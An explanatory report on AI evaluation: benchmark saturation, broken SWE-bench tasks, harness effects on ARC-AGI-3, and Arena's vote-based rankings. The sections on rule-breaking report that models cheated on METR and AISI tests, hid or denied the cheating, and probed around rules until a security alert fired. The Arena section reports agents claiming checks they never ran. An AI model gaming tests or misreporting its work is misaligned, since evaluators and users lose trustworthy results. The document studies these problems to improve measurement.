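*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studies saturation in 60 text-only benchmarks. It records 14 properties of each, including age, size, who wrote the questions and whether the test data are public.

To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap. If the result is *R*, the saturation index is *e*^(−*R*²), which is close to 1 when chance could easily explain the gap and close to 0 when it could not. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which they class as high, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

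The claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated depends on an unusual standard error formula, in which Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. Suppose the best model scores 90% on 10,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 88%. Their formula treats the test as if it had 100 questions, which gives a standard error of 4.4 points and a saturation index of 0.82, so the benchmark counts as saturated. With all 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.44 points and the index is practically zero. When they used the full count on their own data, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same one of five saturation categories. The ranking of benchmarks is therefore more trustworthy than the share reported as saturated.

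The index also doesn't account for how high the scores are. If the top five models all scored around 30%, the benchmark would have a high index even though none had come close to solving it. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and note that a new kind of model could make such a benchmark useful again.

Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Larger tests were less saturated, but this is partly because the formula gives them a smaller standard error.

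Hidden test data made no visible difference to saturation. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that keeping questions private is not enough to keep a benchmark useful, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, so they could easily have missed a real effect. Hidden questions stop models from memorizing answers, but models can still saturate a benchmark by getting better at the task.

Expert-written benchmarks held up better than crowdsourced ones of similar age, but the comparison is difficult because the crowdsourced ones were older on average. The study's examples of durable expert-written tests included ARC-AGI, the visual puzzles mentioned above. Its successor, ARC-AGI-2, did not last long. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score on its private questions in a yearly contest rose from 24% to 91% in one year.

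Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger tests, published error ranges, regular new questions and rules for when to retire a benchmark. New questions can help a test distinguish between models again, but they also remove the fixed scale needed to track progress.

### Two SWE-bench withdrawals in five months

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a report of a bug or missing feature, along with the project's code from before developers addressed the report. It then changes the code, and hidden automated tests check whether the change works and whether it broke anything else. The project's developers wrote those tests to check their own solution, which caused much of the later trouble with the benchmark.

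OpenAI noticed early on that some SWE-bench tasks were unfair. It had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three engineers per task, and kept 500. In August 2024 it released these as a more reliable test, described in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, and they became a standard part of model launches.

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the cause was the models or the test, so it had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI reported serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%) in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). That percentage applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because o3 had trouble with them. The 82 tasks make up about 16% of the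 full benchmark.

The most common flaw was a test that demanded one particular solution. In one task, the tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the task description. A model that fixed the bug correctly but gave its function another name would fail. Other tests checked for things the description left out. In one case, the original code change fixed three separate problems and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one.

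Flaws like these make scores too low. If all 82 tasks were impossible, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, just above the record at the time.

But OpenAI also found contamination, which inflates scores. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered nearly impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to test what they had memorized about every task. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

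GPT-5 had the answers during these conversations, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed them. The results are good evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but they don't show how much this raised their scores. The 31 suspicious successes would add about six percentage points to a score on 500 tasks, but OpenAI published no estimate for the whole benchmark. Because one error lowers scores and another raises them by an unknown amount, there is no simple way to correct the 80.9%.

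OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and told other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI in which OpenAI had found fewer and milder signs of contamination.

That recommendation lasted less than five months. Leading models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks in eight months, and OpenAI decided to audit that benchmark too. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. In a second review, five engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*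 dates the retraction to July 8, 2026.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, because solving every sound task would only get it to 70%. Some broken tasks had tests that checked too little and let incomplete fixes through. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Models may also have guessed or remembered requirements that the description left out.

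The number of broken tasks could be higher, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed. OpenAI also has an interest in how people judge coding benchmarks, since it sells coding models, but this audit undermined a test on which those models were doing well.

The scores still show real progress despite the flaws these audits found. Most of the broken tasks were presumably just as broken when the best score was 23%, so they can't explain a rise of 57 points. Broken tasks matter far more when two models score around 80% and differ by two or three points.

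SWE-bench Verified also shows how hard it is to repair a benchmark, since all 82 flawed tasks had already passed a review by three experts. OpenAI now thinks experienced developers should write new tasks for testing models instead of adapting old discussions between programmers. That should produce clearer descriptions and fairer tests, but it costs more, and the new tasks will need audits too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still publishes results for it. A later section covers whether a project's maintainers would accept code that passes the tests.

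### What a correct answer shows

A benchmark with perfect answer keys and no contamination can still measure the wrong thing. Raji and colleagues made the best-known version of this argument in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). The title refers to a Sesame Street picture book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. Raji and colleagues compare benchmarks such as ImageNet and GLUE to that museum. Each benchmark is a limited collection that particular people assembled for particular reasons, yet researchers treated high scores as progress towards general vision or language understanding. Raji and colleagues argue that no collection of tasks could support that claim, so developers should use benchmarks to make narrower claims about specific tasks.

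The match between capability scores and time horizons is some evidence that benchmarks measure more than their own particular contents. But nearly all of these tests have clear instructions and answers that are easy to check, so their agreement is little evidence about work that has neither.

*Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) systematically reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences to see how well test makers support their claims. Many of the benchmarks were presented as tests of something abstract, such as reasoning, without a clear or widely accepted definition of it. About a quarter relied on convenient material such as existing exams, which can introduce biases that are easy to overlook. An exam that bans calculators, for instance, uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward numbers. Only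 about 16% of the benchmark papers used statistical tests to compare models.

Training can also change what a score means, even when the model has never seen the test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt studied the effect of practising the *kind* of question on a benchmark. They compared 53 models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Newer models did better than older ones trained with the same amount of computing power. After the researchers gave every model the same additional practice on relevant questions, the newer models' advantage essentially disappeared.

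This suggests that developers had become better at preparing models for these tests, and that newer models were otherwise no more capable than older ones trained with the same amount of computing power. Models trained with more computing power still scored higher after all the models had been prepared for the tests, so the result doesn't mean that progress was an illusion. The study covered only two benchmarks, and its models dated from 2024 or earlier, before reasoning models became common.

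When OpenAI's o3 set a record on the first ARC-AGI benchmark, it had already trained on the benchmark's public practice puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. This was allowed, and the puzzles used for scoring were different, but the training makes o3's score harder to compare with that of a model that hadn't practised.

Private questions don't solve this problem, since a developer can write thousands of similar questions without seeing the real ones. Giving every model the same practice before a test would work better. But outsiders usually can't train the leading commercial models this way, and it would be expensive even if they could.

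### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of simple two-dimensional games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. The non-profit ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, now publishes results for two setups. The standard setup gives every model the same basic interface and lets it keep only the notes it chooses to write down. The adapted setup uses the provider's own memory features, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and summarize long histories.

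GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one. The table gives the figures for several models, mostly as reported by Faisal and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

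The two columns support different conclusions. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by almost 11 points on the standard setup, while GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon are 2.5 points apart on the adapted one. Comparing scores across the columns is misleading. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI proclaimed a new era of artificial general intelligence based on GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%. That is 92 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but about 37 of those points come from switching setups. The other 55 are still a very large improvement for one generation of models.

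ARC Prize introduced the second setup after a dispute with OpenAI. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at these games. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its researchers explained that the standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. When the record of moves grew too long, the setup also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI changed both settings to match its own products, and the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much text.

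ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that it used the same approach for everyone, without provider-specific features, so that comparisons would be fair. The higher score is a better guide to what GPT-5.6 Sol can do in OpenAI's products. A shared interface is better for comparing companies, but it isn't entirely neutral. Losing access to earlier reasoning will lower the score of a model trained to rely on it more than that of a model that learned to write good notes.

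The setup can also matter more than the amount of reasoning. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% depending on its effort setting. On the adapted one, it scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting, including "none". Strangely, on the standard setup the model scored twice as high with no reasoning effort (35.2%) as with low effort (17.5%). ARC Prize runs each test only once, so it is hard to say how much of that difference was luck.

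The obvious remedy is to publish the setup along with the score. ARC Prize now labels every result, releases its testing code and reports the cost. The Center for AI Safety took a similar approach in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. It first reproduced OpenAI's published numbers for an existing model to validate its setup, then documented its hardware.

Others can check a result when its details are published, but they may not be able to afford it. Each of the 12 GPT-6 Astra runs cost between $17,000 and $50,000, above the $10,000 limit per run in ARC Prize's own testing policy.

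ARC Prize also tries to limit contamination. It keeps the scoring games off the internet, makes providers agree not to retain them and plans to release a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It calls the scoring games "semi-private" because they must still pass through the providers' computers, and it admits that some may leak over time. To detect leaks, it compares scores on the semi-private and public games. It expects models to do better on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3, which are easier, but GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on them than on the public ones. There are only 25 public games, so this may not mean much, but it shows that the comparison is a rough way to look for leaks.

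### Why a low score is weak evidence of inability

The ARC-AGI-3 dispute is a case of weak elicitation, which testers can miss even when they read the model's work closely. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reviewed 160 recorded games to find out why the two models had scored below 1%. OpenAI's researchers later looked at GPT-5.6 Sol's games and at first also thought the model wasn't very bright. They then traced much of its confusion to the missing memory, which made it forget its plan after every move.

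A small budget can also make a score understate ability. On the first ARC-AGI benchmark, o3 scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's $10,000 limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Whether the lower figure understates o3's ability depends on the purpose. It is more useful to someone who has to pay for each answer, while the higher figure works better as an early warning. But more reasoning doesn't always cost more. GPT-6 Astra's best run on the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup was also its cheapest.

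Problems with the test environment can make a benchmark score understate a model's ability. In the original SWE-bench, a correct solution could fail because of the operating system or Python version on the tester's computer. Epoch AI uses only the 484 of 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks that it has validated on its own systems. If an evaluator ran all 500 without checking, failures on the other 16 could lower a model's score by up to about three percentage points.

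To avoid these problems, evaluators can fix the environment, raise the budget and test several setups before concluding that a model can't do something, but it is hard to know when they have tried enough. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with one setup and 38.3% with another, and nobody knows whether a third would have given 60%. Extra software can also do part of the task for the model. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with a system that let it write and run its own programs during the games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no such help.

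### When models break the rules of a test

Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, and the uncertainty it causes can be enormous. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June on its collection of software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon. The model often broke the rules or exploited faults in the test instead of doing the task as intended. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. It calculated the time horizon in three ways:

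| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | – |

The first estimate is about a day and a half of work, and the last is almost seven working weeks. With a doubling every seven months, the trend METR found up to early 2025, going from the first to the last would take more than two and a half years. The upper end of the middle range, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

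The results differ so much because METR has few long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes more than 100 tasks, the longest of which take a person about a day. If the model appears to succeed at most of the long ones, the curve stays above 50% throughout the test's range, so the estimate becomes an extrapolation.

None of the three ways to score attempts in which the model cheated is clearly right. Counting them all as failures probably makes the time horizon too short, because the model might have been able to do some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out biases the estimate if the model cheats more often on tasks it finds difficult, and in this case it also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

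METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement, so quoting 11.3 hours or 270 hours as the model's time horizon is a mistake. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models in software and research work, based on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to judge one model, but because the conclusion relies partly on the trend, it isn't independent evidence that the trend is continuing.

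OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication because METR had received confidential information. METR says the review was meant to protect that information and that it did not change the conclusions.

Models other than GPT-5.6 Sol also try to cheat. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of text in a simulated computer system while staying within set rules. According to The Next Web, all five models it examined tried to cheat at least some of the time. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often. Testers therefore can't use a model's capability to correct for cheating and have to check each model separately.

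AISI used another AI model to search the records for cheating, and AISI treats the resulting rates as minimums because the monitor can miss cases. When asked, the models didn't reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

AISI therefore also has people read the records for its published capability results. To its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated those results. But even careful readers can rule out only the cheating they recognize, and evaluators may not have time to read the records when developers release models in quick succession.

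Better-designed tests would leave fewer opportunities to cheat, and clearer rules might also help, since METR thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat. But AISI accidentally made one task impossible to solve, and the model kept looking for a way around the rules until it set off a security alert. Under pass-or-fail scoring, that run would have counted as an ordinary failure.

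## What users judge: a survey of informal testing and pooled votes

An audit can find a benchmark's broken questions, but researchers have to study users to explain why a model with excellent scores might disappoint them. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who try models for themselves, collected reviewers' published comparisons, and ran an experiment on whether different users would prefer different models.

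### How people test models

The 51 people in the survey were volunteers from social media sites such as X and Reddit. Nearly half were AI experts, nearly half had some other technical background, and 92% used AI tools every day. Of the 51, 82% said they had tested a model informally, and most of the others weren't sure.

Users most often tried tasks from their own work (74%) or compared the answers of different models (65%). Some gave deliberately vague instructions to see how a model would handle them (45%), or ran the same prompt again to see whether the answer changed (39%). About half made up their prompts as they went along, and only 10% had a consistent set. Improvised prompts differ slightly from one model to the next, so a new model may seem better just because it got easier ones.

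Of the people surveyed, 92% judged answers by whether they were correct, which is also what most benchmarks measure. But 59% also looked for clarity, and 41% for how well an answer fitted into their work. When asked what benchmarks fail to measure, 61% named fit with their own work, 41% named style, and 34% named the handling of vague requests.

In the survey, 86% had come across a model that felt significantly better or worse than its scores suggested. The question asked whether this had ever happened, so the figure doesn't show widespread distrust of benchmarks. Another question asked how closely people's impressions matched published scores, on a scale from 1 to 7. Half chose 5 or 6, about a quarter chose 2 or 3, and nobody chose 1 or 7. These users seem to find benchmark scores roughly right most of the time, with some memorable exceptions. The percentages imply that only 44 people answered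 these two questions, and people who volunteer for a study of "vibe-testing" probably do more of it than most.

Itzhak and colleagues then collected 40 public comparisons of models: 20 YouTube videos, 10 Reddit threads, and 10 blog posts and news articles. They had two AI models pick out each case in which a reviewer tried a particular task and gave a subjective opinion, and they checked the results by hand. (They chose the two models by vibe-testing them.)

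The researchers sorted the differences among reviewers into seven features of prompts, such as how much background the tester gives and how strict the instructions are, and eleven features of judgement, such as clarity, tone and how often the tester has to struggle to get what they want. Two people can disagree about a model because they gave it different tasks or because they wanted different things from the same answer. The collection doesn't show how common each testing habit is, since the researchers picked the reports for variety and left out any that discussed only benchmark scores.

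### Four invented users

If people differ in both ways, which model wins could depend on the user. To test this, Itzhak and colleagues took 100 problems from each of two benchmarks of short Python exercises, MBPP+ and HumanEval+. They invented four users: a beginner, an intermediate learner, an AI researcher and an advanced developer. GPT-5.1 then rewrote each problem as each user might have asked it.

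One of the original problems asks for a function that checks whether two numbers differ in exactly one binary digit. In the beginner's version, a statistics student asks for the same function, with a simple explanation before each block of code, a recap and a few small experiments to try. The advanced developer wants only the finished code and a very brief note on how it works. As a control, the researchers made neutral rewrites, which changed the wording without adding anything about the user.

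Two models answered every version, and three AI judges compared the answers from the invented user's point of view. If only one answer passed the benchmark's tests, it won. Otherwise the judges chose based on clarity, tone, fit with the user's work and similar qualities, weighted by how much that user was supposed to care about each. They judged every pair twice, swapping the order of the answers, because AI judges can favour whichever comes first.

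The clearest reversal came when GPT-5.1 faced GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model that OpenAI lets anyone download. These are GPT-5.1's win rates on the MBPP+ problems:

| Invented user | Original problem | Neutral rewrite | Rewrite for this user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

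By default, GPT-5.1 tends to give short answers that go straight to the solution, while GPT-OSS-20B writes long explanations, as a tutor would. The original problems contain no request for an explanation, so the judges acting for the beginner preferred GPT-OSS-20B, which explained things anyway. When the prompt included one, GPT-5.1 also explained its answer and usually won. The better choice for a beginner therefore depends on whether the beginner asks for an explanation.

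Correctness explained little of this result. When the researchers counted a problem as a tie whenever both models solved it, 94% of the beginner's original problems were ties, and GPT-5.1's win rate rose only from 2% to 10% with the rewrites. A benchmark that scores only whether code is correct would show the two models as almost equal.

The extra length of the rewritten prompts doesn't explain the whole change either. Adding only one to three words, such as asking for a "simple" function, raised GPT-5.1's win rate for the beginner from 3% to 16%. But in a comparison of two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, the larger one won 54% of the time for the beginner both before and after the rewrites.

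The 77% is less reliable than the table suggests. GPT-5.1 wrote the new prompts, answered them and served as one of the judges, and GPT-OSS-20B also judged its own answers. AI judges tend to favour their own answers. The voting website Arena reported in September 2026 that they choose those answers 70% more often than people do. When Itzhak and colleagues left out both models' votes, the beginner's figure still rose from 7% to 72%. But when another model wrote the prompts and GPT-5.1 didn't judge, the figure rose only from 4% to 40%, so GPT-OSS-20B remained ahead. That result may be biased towards GPT-OSS-20B, which was still one of the two judges.

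It is also unclear whether people would agree with the AI judges. Six graduate students judged 32 comparisons for the beginner and the advanced developer. On the original problems, pairs of students agreed 94% of the time, and students agreed with AI judges 89% of the time. On the rewritten problems, these figures fell to 40% and 50%, no better than chance. There were only eight rewritten items, the answers were long, and some students admitted to skimming. The researchers call this part inconclusive. The students judged different pairs of models from those behind the 3% and 77% figures, so nobody has checked those figures directly against human opinion.

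The experiment covered only short coding problems with a single reply. It is good evidence that changing the prompt and the judge's priorities can reverse a ranking, but only weak evidence about which model real beginners would prefer.

### Turning votes into ratings

Someone choosing a model for many people needs more than one tester's preferences. The best-known attempt to collect preferences from many users is Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was first called Chatbot Arena, then LMArena, and became Arena in January 2026. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, called it the go-to place for "vibes-based evaluation". By June 2026 its users had cast more than 82 million votes, according to Arena.

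A visitor types any prompt they like, and two randomly chosen models answer it. The visitor votes for the better answer without knowing which models answered, so a company's reputation can't sway the vote.

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, in *Chatbot Arena*, turn these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each model a single strength, and the chance that one model beats another depends only on the difference between their strengths:

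probability that A beats B = σ(*a* − *b*)

Here *a* and *b* are the two models' strengths, and σ is the same S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues used for capability scores. An opposing model replaces the benchmark. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, so two models can get comparable ratings without being compared directly if they have faced some of the same opponents.

Arena reports the results in points like those of chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

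probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

Suppose model A has a rating of 1,400 and model B has 1,300. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56. So A should win 1/(1 + 0.56), or 64%, of their contests.

We can also work out how many votes it takes to tell two models apart. The last column gives the number of direct votes at which the 95% range around the expected result just excludes an even split, ignoring ties:

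| Lead in points | Expected win rate | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% | about 18,600 |
| 10 | 51.4% | about 4,600 |
| 50 | 57.1% | about 190 |
| 100 | 64.0% | about 50 |

A popular website can quickly collect 4,600 votes comparing two models, which is more comparisons than any single tester will make. Arena still treats models within five points of each other as statistically indistinguishable. Even a real lead that small would hardly matter to a user, because the lower-rated model would win 49% of the time.

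### Do votes agree with benchmarks?

Votes and benchmark scores roughly agree. Ho and colleagues found that their capability rankings broadly matched what users say, and other voting sites show a similar pattern. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown*, a rival ranking based on votes, has a table that runs to December 2025, and models from the last few months of that year hold most of the top places.

The details fit less well. GPT-5 at medium effort is 24th in that table, one place above Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, but on Epoch AI's capability index it scores 150 and Maverick scores 132. The chat version of GPT-5 shares eighth place, so voters didn't dislike everything about GPT-5. The table lists five Claude models both with and without extended reasoning, and four rank slightly lower with it. Each of those differences could easily be luck. Still, reasoning raises scores on hard benchmarks considerably,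 and here it seems to make almost no difference to how much people like the answers. Perhaps most of their prompts were too easy for it to matter.

Voters also respond to how an answer looks. A long answer with headings and bullet points can seem more thorough than a short one, whether or not it contains more useful information. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors (2025)* warns that developers may fit their models to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

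Statisticians can partly correct for this by adding the difference in length and formatting to the equation. If longer answers win more often no matter which model wrote them, the new term accounts for that advantage and the ratings reflect what remains. LMArena has worked on such corrections for style and sentiment. But some long answers win because they are more helpful, and the correction may remove part of that advantage too. LMArena doesn't regard a preference for style as a mistake, and it has defended developers who use its data to make models that people like better.

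### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it announced that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena, in a statement Willison reproduced. That score put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. But people could only download a different version, and users quickly noticed that it lacked the lively, emoji-filled style of the one on the leaderboard.

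LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could judge for themselves. In these, the experimental version consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). In a statement quoted by Willison, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena changed its rules and added the public version. By April 11, the public version ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all of them months old, according to AIChief (2025).

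Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks the public version 15th of 101 models on the capability index at the time of its release, which is respectable but well below second. The benchmark battery gave a better idea of the model people could download, mainly because it tested that version.

The two versions may have differed in more than style, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of emoji. The case does show that a developer can move a model far up a ranking by tuning it for voters. Informal testing also worked here, since ordinary users noticed the mismatch within days by trying the model.

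### How much does private testing help?

Later that month, Singh and colleagues published a broader criticism, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). They found that LMArena let developers test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best result, and that Meta, Google and Amazon had benefited most. One company had tested 27 private versions before a release. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

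Choosing the highest of several ratings favours whichever version was lucky. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found that testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. LMArena calculated that a developer testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes would gain about 11 points, and that this gain would shrink to nothing as new votes came in.

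A rough calculation supports LMArena's estimate of the size of the effect. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, chance typically moves a rating by about six points. The luckiest of 50 identical models should then be rated roughly 14 points too high, which is close to LMArena's figure. A gain of 100 points from testing ten versions would require their ratings to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, around ten times what chance would cause. Differences that large would mostly be real differences in how much voters liked the versions.

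Singh and colleagues also put identical models on the site and got different scores. LMArena replied that the scores in one example, 1069 and 1054, had error ranges of around 20 points or more, so chance could easily explain the gap.

The critics' estimate that training on Arena data could improve performance by 112% is also weak evidence about the live ranking. According to LMArena, it came from Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by an AI rather than by human voters. The critics said 8.8% of the ranked models were open, while LMArena said 40.9% because it also counted models such as Llama that anyone can download.

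But LMArena's reply doesn't fully answer the criticism. A developer that tests 27 versions learns a lot about what voters like, even if luck adds only a few points to its final score. LMArena said that any developer could do the same, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that large companies submit more versions because they build more models. Cohere itself had tested nine since the start of 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. Equal access still favours companies that can afford to make many versions, and it rewards them for pleasing voters, which may not make a model more capable.

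LMArena promised to state that everyone may test several versions and to mark retired models. It also said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in. The label addresses lucky scores at launch, when a rating gets the most attention.

### A business that ranks its customers

Arena now has a financial stake in how developers see it. In January 2026, LMArena (2026) announced $150 million in new funding at a valuation of $1.7 billion. It earns money by selling evaluations to AI companies and other businesses, and it works with OpenAI, Google and xAI, whose models it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its annualized revenue had reached $100 million by June. None of this shows that it has favoured a customer. Its ranking software and some of its data are public,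 so outsiders can check the calculation, but they can't easily check which private tests took place.

Arena can now rank a new model in under an hour, without waiting for people to vote on it. Its *Product Changelog* (2026) gives July 30 as the launch date of AutoEval, which uses an AI model trained on millions of past votes to predict how people would vote. When Arena tested AutoEval on models released after the training data ended, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation above 0.98. AutoEval picked the right winner more than 90% of the time when the true gap was over ten points.

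AutoEval forecasts the votes well, but it adds no independent evidence about the models. If voters overrate long answers, a model trained on their votes will overrate them too. Arena labels the predicted scores and updates them when enough people have voted.

### What pooling votes can and can't fix

With enough votes, luck matters little and no single person's taste decides the result, but the average may not match any voter's taste. Suppose half the voters were like the invented beginner and half like the advanced developer, all using the original prompts. GPT-5.1 would win 3% of the time with the first group and 91% with the second, or 47% overall. The formula would put it about 21 points behind GPT-OSS-20B, almost a tie, although nearly every voter would have a strong preference. Arena publishes separate rankings for subjects such as coding, which helps if users within a subject want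 similar things.

More votes don't help when voters can't tell whether an answer is true. In July 2026 Arena published a check of more than two million factual claims from its contests. The company calibrated AI agents on claims with carefully verified answers, then had them look up the contest claims on the web. In ordinary text conversations 87% of the claims were true, and the average answer contained five. If errors were independent, about half of answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim.

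Arena, the company that collects the votes, found only a weak positive correlation between models' ratings for voter preference and for factual accuracy, and described the two as largely independent. People generally preferred Anthropic's models, while OpenAI's newest ones were generally more factual. This is the strongest evidence in the dispute over what votes measure. It doesn't mean that voters ignore mistakes, because a model that refuses to answer makes no false claims but isn't much use, and a long answer can be both more helpful and more likely to contain an error.

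Arena now lets users switch on a ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy, which gets a weight of 25% by default. The accuracy measure covers only claims that the agents can check on the web, so it can't detect a flawed argument or a bad business plan.

Voting on one reply also reveals little about long jobs. A person can compare two explanations in a minute, but it would take much longer to compare two finished programs. In June 2026 Arena (2026) therefore introduced a separate ranking for agents, without votes between pairs. It gives each user's session a randomly chosen model and records what happens. The first version combined five measures:

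- whether the user marks the task as a success
- whether the user praises the work more than they complain about it
- whether the agent fixes mistakes when the user points them out
- how quickly the agent recovers after one of its commands fails
- whether it tries to use tools that don't exist

Users are randomly assigned a model, so a difference in results is unlikely to come from one model having easier users. The tasks are also closer to real work than a typical chat is. In one week people gave the agents about 160,000 tasks, most often writing code, and downloaded more than 50,000 files. The company revised the measures in November, so scores from before and after may not be comparable.

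The first three measures still depend on what the user notices. Arena found that agents usually complete every part of a request, but sometimes leave one part unfinished and present the work as complete. In a study of 90,000 sessions, published in October, Arena found that even leading models sometimes claimed to have run checks they hadn't run. A user who doesn't notice this may well mark the task as a success.

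## Single prompts and hands-on tests: what they caught and what they got wrong

Pooled votes show which answers people prefer on average, but they are a poor way to discover a model's unexpected abilities. Users have usually discovered such abilities by trying odd prompts and publishing the results. Some of these reports identified them well before benchmarks did, but others led people to conclusions that a better prompt or the next model overturned.

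### Abilities that users found first

In mid-2020, GPT-3's first users could give it any task by typing text for it to continue. They soon found it could write literary parodies, rewrite legal language in plain English and turn a short description into working code for a web page. HumanEval, which became a standard benchmark for writing code, came out a year later.

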